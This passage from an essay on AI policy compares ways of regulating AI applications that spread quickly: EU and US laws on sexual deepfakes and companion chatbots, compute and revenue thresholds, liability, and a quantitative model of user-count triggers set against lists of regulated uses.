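The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the "widespread use" of these systems as a reason for the ban, so the ban was openly a response to their take-off. It applies to systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also applies to any other system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without major technical changes, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

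The second part of the ban avoids some of the difficulty of listing uses by making each company foresee the misuse of its own product, so legislators did not have to guess which image generator people would misuse. The company's task is easier because it can test its product and read users' complaints.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027 and those for Annex I from August 2027 to August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only bought time. The Commission correctly identified software for screening job applicants as important in April 2021, so bad forecasting did not cause the delay of more than six and a half years before these duties apply to it.

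Most high-risk systems that go on sale before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could grow from a thousand customers to a million without meeting the new requirements. Most AI products change so often that few are likely to keep the exemption for long, but the exemption still gives companies another reason to launch early in a market where an early lead may already help them.

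### Laws written after take-off

American states wrote rules for companion chatbots once the products were popular. Character.AI was popular by March 2023, but New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both laws require companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to make clear that the companion is not human. California also requires companies to regularly remind users they know are children to take a break.

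Waiting let legislators respond to harms that had already occurred. Probably no one writing a law on chatbots in 2019 would have thought to require break reminders. But the delay left users without these protections during the years when the best-known app grew fastest.

The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. It gave websites another year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a request. Virginia already had a law against sharing intimate images without consent, and it extended that law to faked images in 2019, less than two years after the Reddit videos became common.

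Virginia's legislators only had to widen the definition of a harm the law already recognised. This suggests that laws based on harms can be easier to update than laws based on lists of technologies. But Virginia's law was narrower than the EU's ban, because it punished people who shared the images and did not require the makers of image generators to prevent them.

### Rules that do not list uses

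Collingridge's remedy was to rely less on foresight by keeping technologies and decisions flexible, taking small steps and learning quickly from mistakes. Several current AI policies try to avoid predicting how AI will be used, though each still depends on some kind of forecast.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which starts in January 2027, also applies to large developers and requires reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits.

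These laws require a forecast of who will be able to build dangerous models, but not of which application will take off. Epoch AI estimates that both GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 fall below California's threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations now will take 10^25 in about 15 months. A fixed threshold will then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. Lawmakers can lower it, but how often they need to depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is very uncertain.

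Revenue thresholds also miss some widespread harms. Character.AI's revenue in August 2026 was equivalent to about $64 million a year, far below SB 53's $500 million threshold. SB 53 was designed to prevent catastrophes rather than emotional dependence, so laws like it can't replace rules about particular uses.

**Commitments triggered by capabilities.** Some developers promise stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. OpenAI's rating of biological and chemical risk works this way. Most forecasters did not expect the rating to rise in 2025, but the company could still respond when it did. These commitments still require developers to guess which abilities to test for. They are also of little use where the danger comes from how many people use a product, as with companion chatbots, which can make users dependent on them without any exceptional ability.

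OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest version, so that it could look for misuse before releasing larger ones. Staged release works if harm appears at an early stage and the first users resemble later ones. The company must also be able to control the pace, which Sora's invitation system failed to do when the app took off within days.

**Monitoring and incident reports.** Reports of actual harm require the least foresight, but someone still has to decide what counts as an incident and who must report it. The AI Act's reporting duties apply to high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models. The provider of a companion app in neither group has no such duty under the Act, so the official reports leave out incidents that could show the use belongs on the high-risk list. This helps explain why the Commission's review had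 to rely on a database of news stories.

**Liability.** People harmed by a product can sue its maker, even if legislators never anticipated the product. New EU rules for products sold from 9 December 2026 explicitly cover software and do not require injured people to prove that the maker was careless. The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to predict harm themselves, though a weaker one if they have little money to pay damages, as with Character.AI after its bankruptcy.

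Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means making society better at absorbing harm, whatever form it takes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the main defences against phishing belong in email filters and browsers rather than in AI models. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, while a filter can check where the message came from and where its links lead. Those checks work regardless of which model the thief used.

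This approach depends least on forecasting products, but governments still have to decide which defences to pay for. A country that spent heavily on protecting voters from deepfakes in 2024 would have prepared for a bigger problem than the one it faced. Defences also do little against some harms. Even if websites quickly take down a sexual deepfake, classmates of the victim who saw it will still remember it.

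### A product that grows a hundredfold

An *adoption trigger* applies duties to a product once it reaches a certain number of users. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess the risks they create and submit to independent audits. The 2026 amendments put the Commission in charge of supervising AI systems that qualify as such platforms or are built into them, partly because of their reach.

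Suppose a product grows at a constant percentage rate from 1 million users at launch to 100 million a year later. It has 100^(t/12) million users after t months, and the number doubles about every 55 days. A rule triggered at 10 million users would apply to the product after six months, whatever people use it for, while a list of regulated uses would cover it only if one of its uses is on the list.

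The product reaches 10 million users after six months. If the company then has four months to comply, as large platforms do, its duties begin after 10 months. If the law instead lists regulated uses, the duties begin at launch for a listed use. For an unlisted use, they begin after 18.5 months if the government notices the problem at 10 million users and then needs 12.5 months to change the law, the time between the Commission's proposal of November 2025 and the start of the deepfake ban. The last column shows user-months (one person using the product for one month), assuming the product keeps 100 million users after its first year.

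| Rule | Duties begin | Users at that point | Use before duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| List that includes the use | At launch | 1 million | 0 |
| Trigger at 10 million users | Month 10 | 46 million | 118 million user-months |
| List that omits the use | Month 18.5 | 100 million | 908 million user-months |

If harm is proportional to use and the duties are equally effective, the better rule depends on the probability p that the list includes the use. The list does better on average if

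(1 − p) × 908 < 118,

which means p must be above 0.87. Legislators would have to be at least 87% sure that their list contained the next harmful use to take off. The EU's omissions don't tell us how often its list is right, because they leave out the uses that the drafters correctly included. But 87% is a demanding standard for a list that legislators may not revise for years. They could also use both rules, listing the most dangerous uses in advance and relying on the trigger for everything else.

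Setting the trigger also requires a forecast, because the product keeps growing while the company prepares to comply. For the duties to begin at 10 million users, legislators would have to set the threshold at 2.2 million (10 million divided by 100^(4/12)). In a market with a tail exponent of 1.2, that lower threshold would cover about six times as many products, most of which would never reach 10 million. Slow reporting adds to the delay, and the duties might not begin until month 16 if companies counted their users only every six months.

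Some products also have no reliable user count. For example, nobody knows how many people run an open-weight model on their own computers. An adoption trigger is also useless against harm that a single user could cause, such as a biological attack, so precautions against that harm have to come before release.

### The case for anticipating anyway

Supporters of *anticipatory governance* would say that much of this criticism misunderstands the purpose of looking ahead. The political scientist David Guston, one of its main proponents, distinguishes anticipation from prediction. He compares anticipation to physical exercise, which prepares people for tasks they can't specify in advance. In practice, anticipatory governance involves working through several possible futures, consulting the public early and including social scientists in technical research.

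The history of the AI Act gives this view some support. The people who warned about general-purpose AI in August 2021 did not predict ChatGPT or its 100 million users. But because they had raised the problem, member states had provisions ready when ChatGPT arrived, and the Parliament could build on more than a year of debate. Such preparation can be uneven, though. Sexual deepfakes were easier to foresee than ChatGPT because they already existed, but the ban on them came much later.

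A second argument for acting early is that some harms can't be undone. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of irreversible harm. It is worth taking if the chance of that harm is above 2%, even though the harm probably won't happen. A forecaster who can't tell 5% from 10% can still justify it. This reasoning requires some confidence that the chance isn't far below 2%, and a government that applied it to every harm it could imagine could spend its whole budget on precautions.

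Regulators can also influence what they are trying to predict. In Arthur's model, a government that bought the first ten copies of technology A would lock in the whole market, making its own forecast that A would win come true. Real governments have less power, but they are large customers and can ban products. Defaults can also affect what spreads, as Deezer's decision not to recommend AI-generated tracks suggests.

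Regulators who influence which AI applications spread can better predict the outcome, but their choice may still be a bad one. A government that backs the worse technology early could make its mistake hard to reverse. The case for banning a clearly harmful use, such as making sexual images of people without their consent, is therefore stronger than the case for choosing which useful application should succeed.
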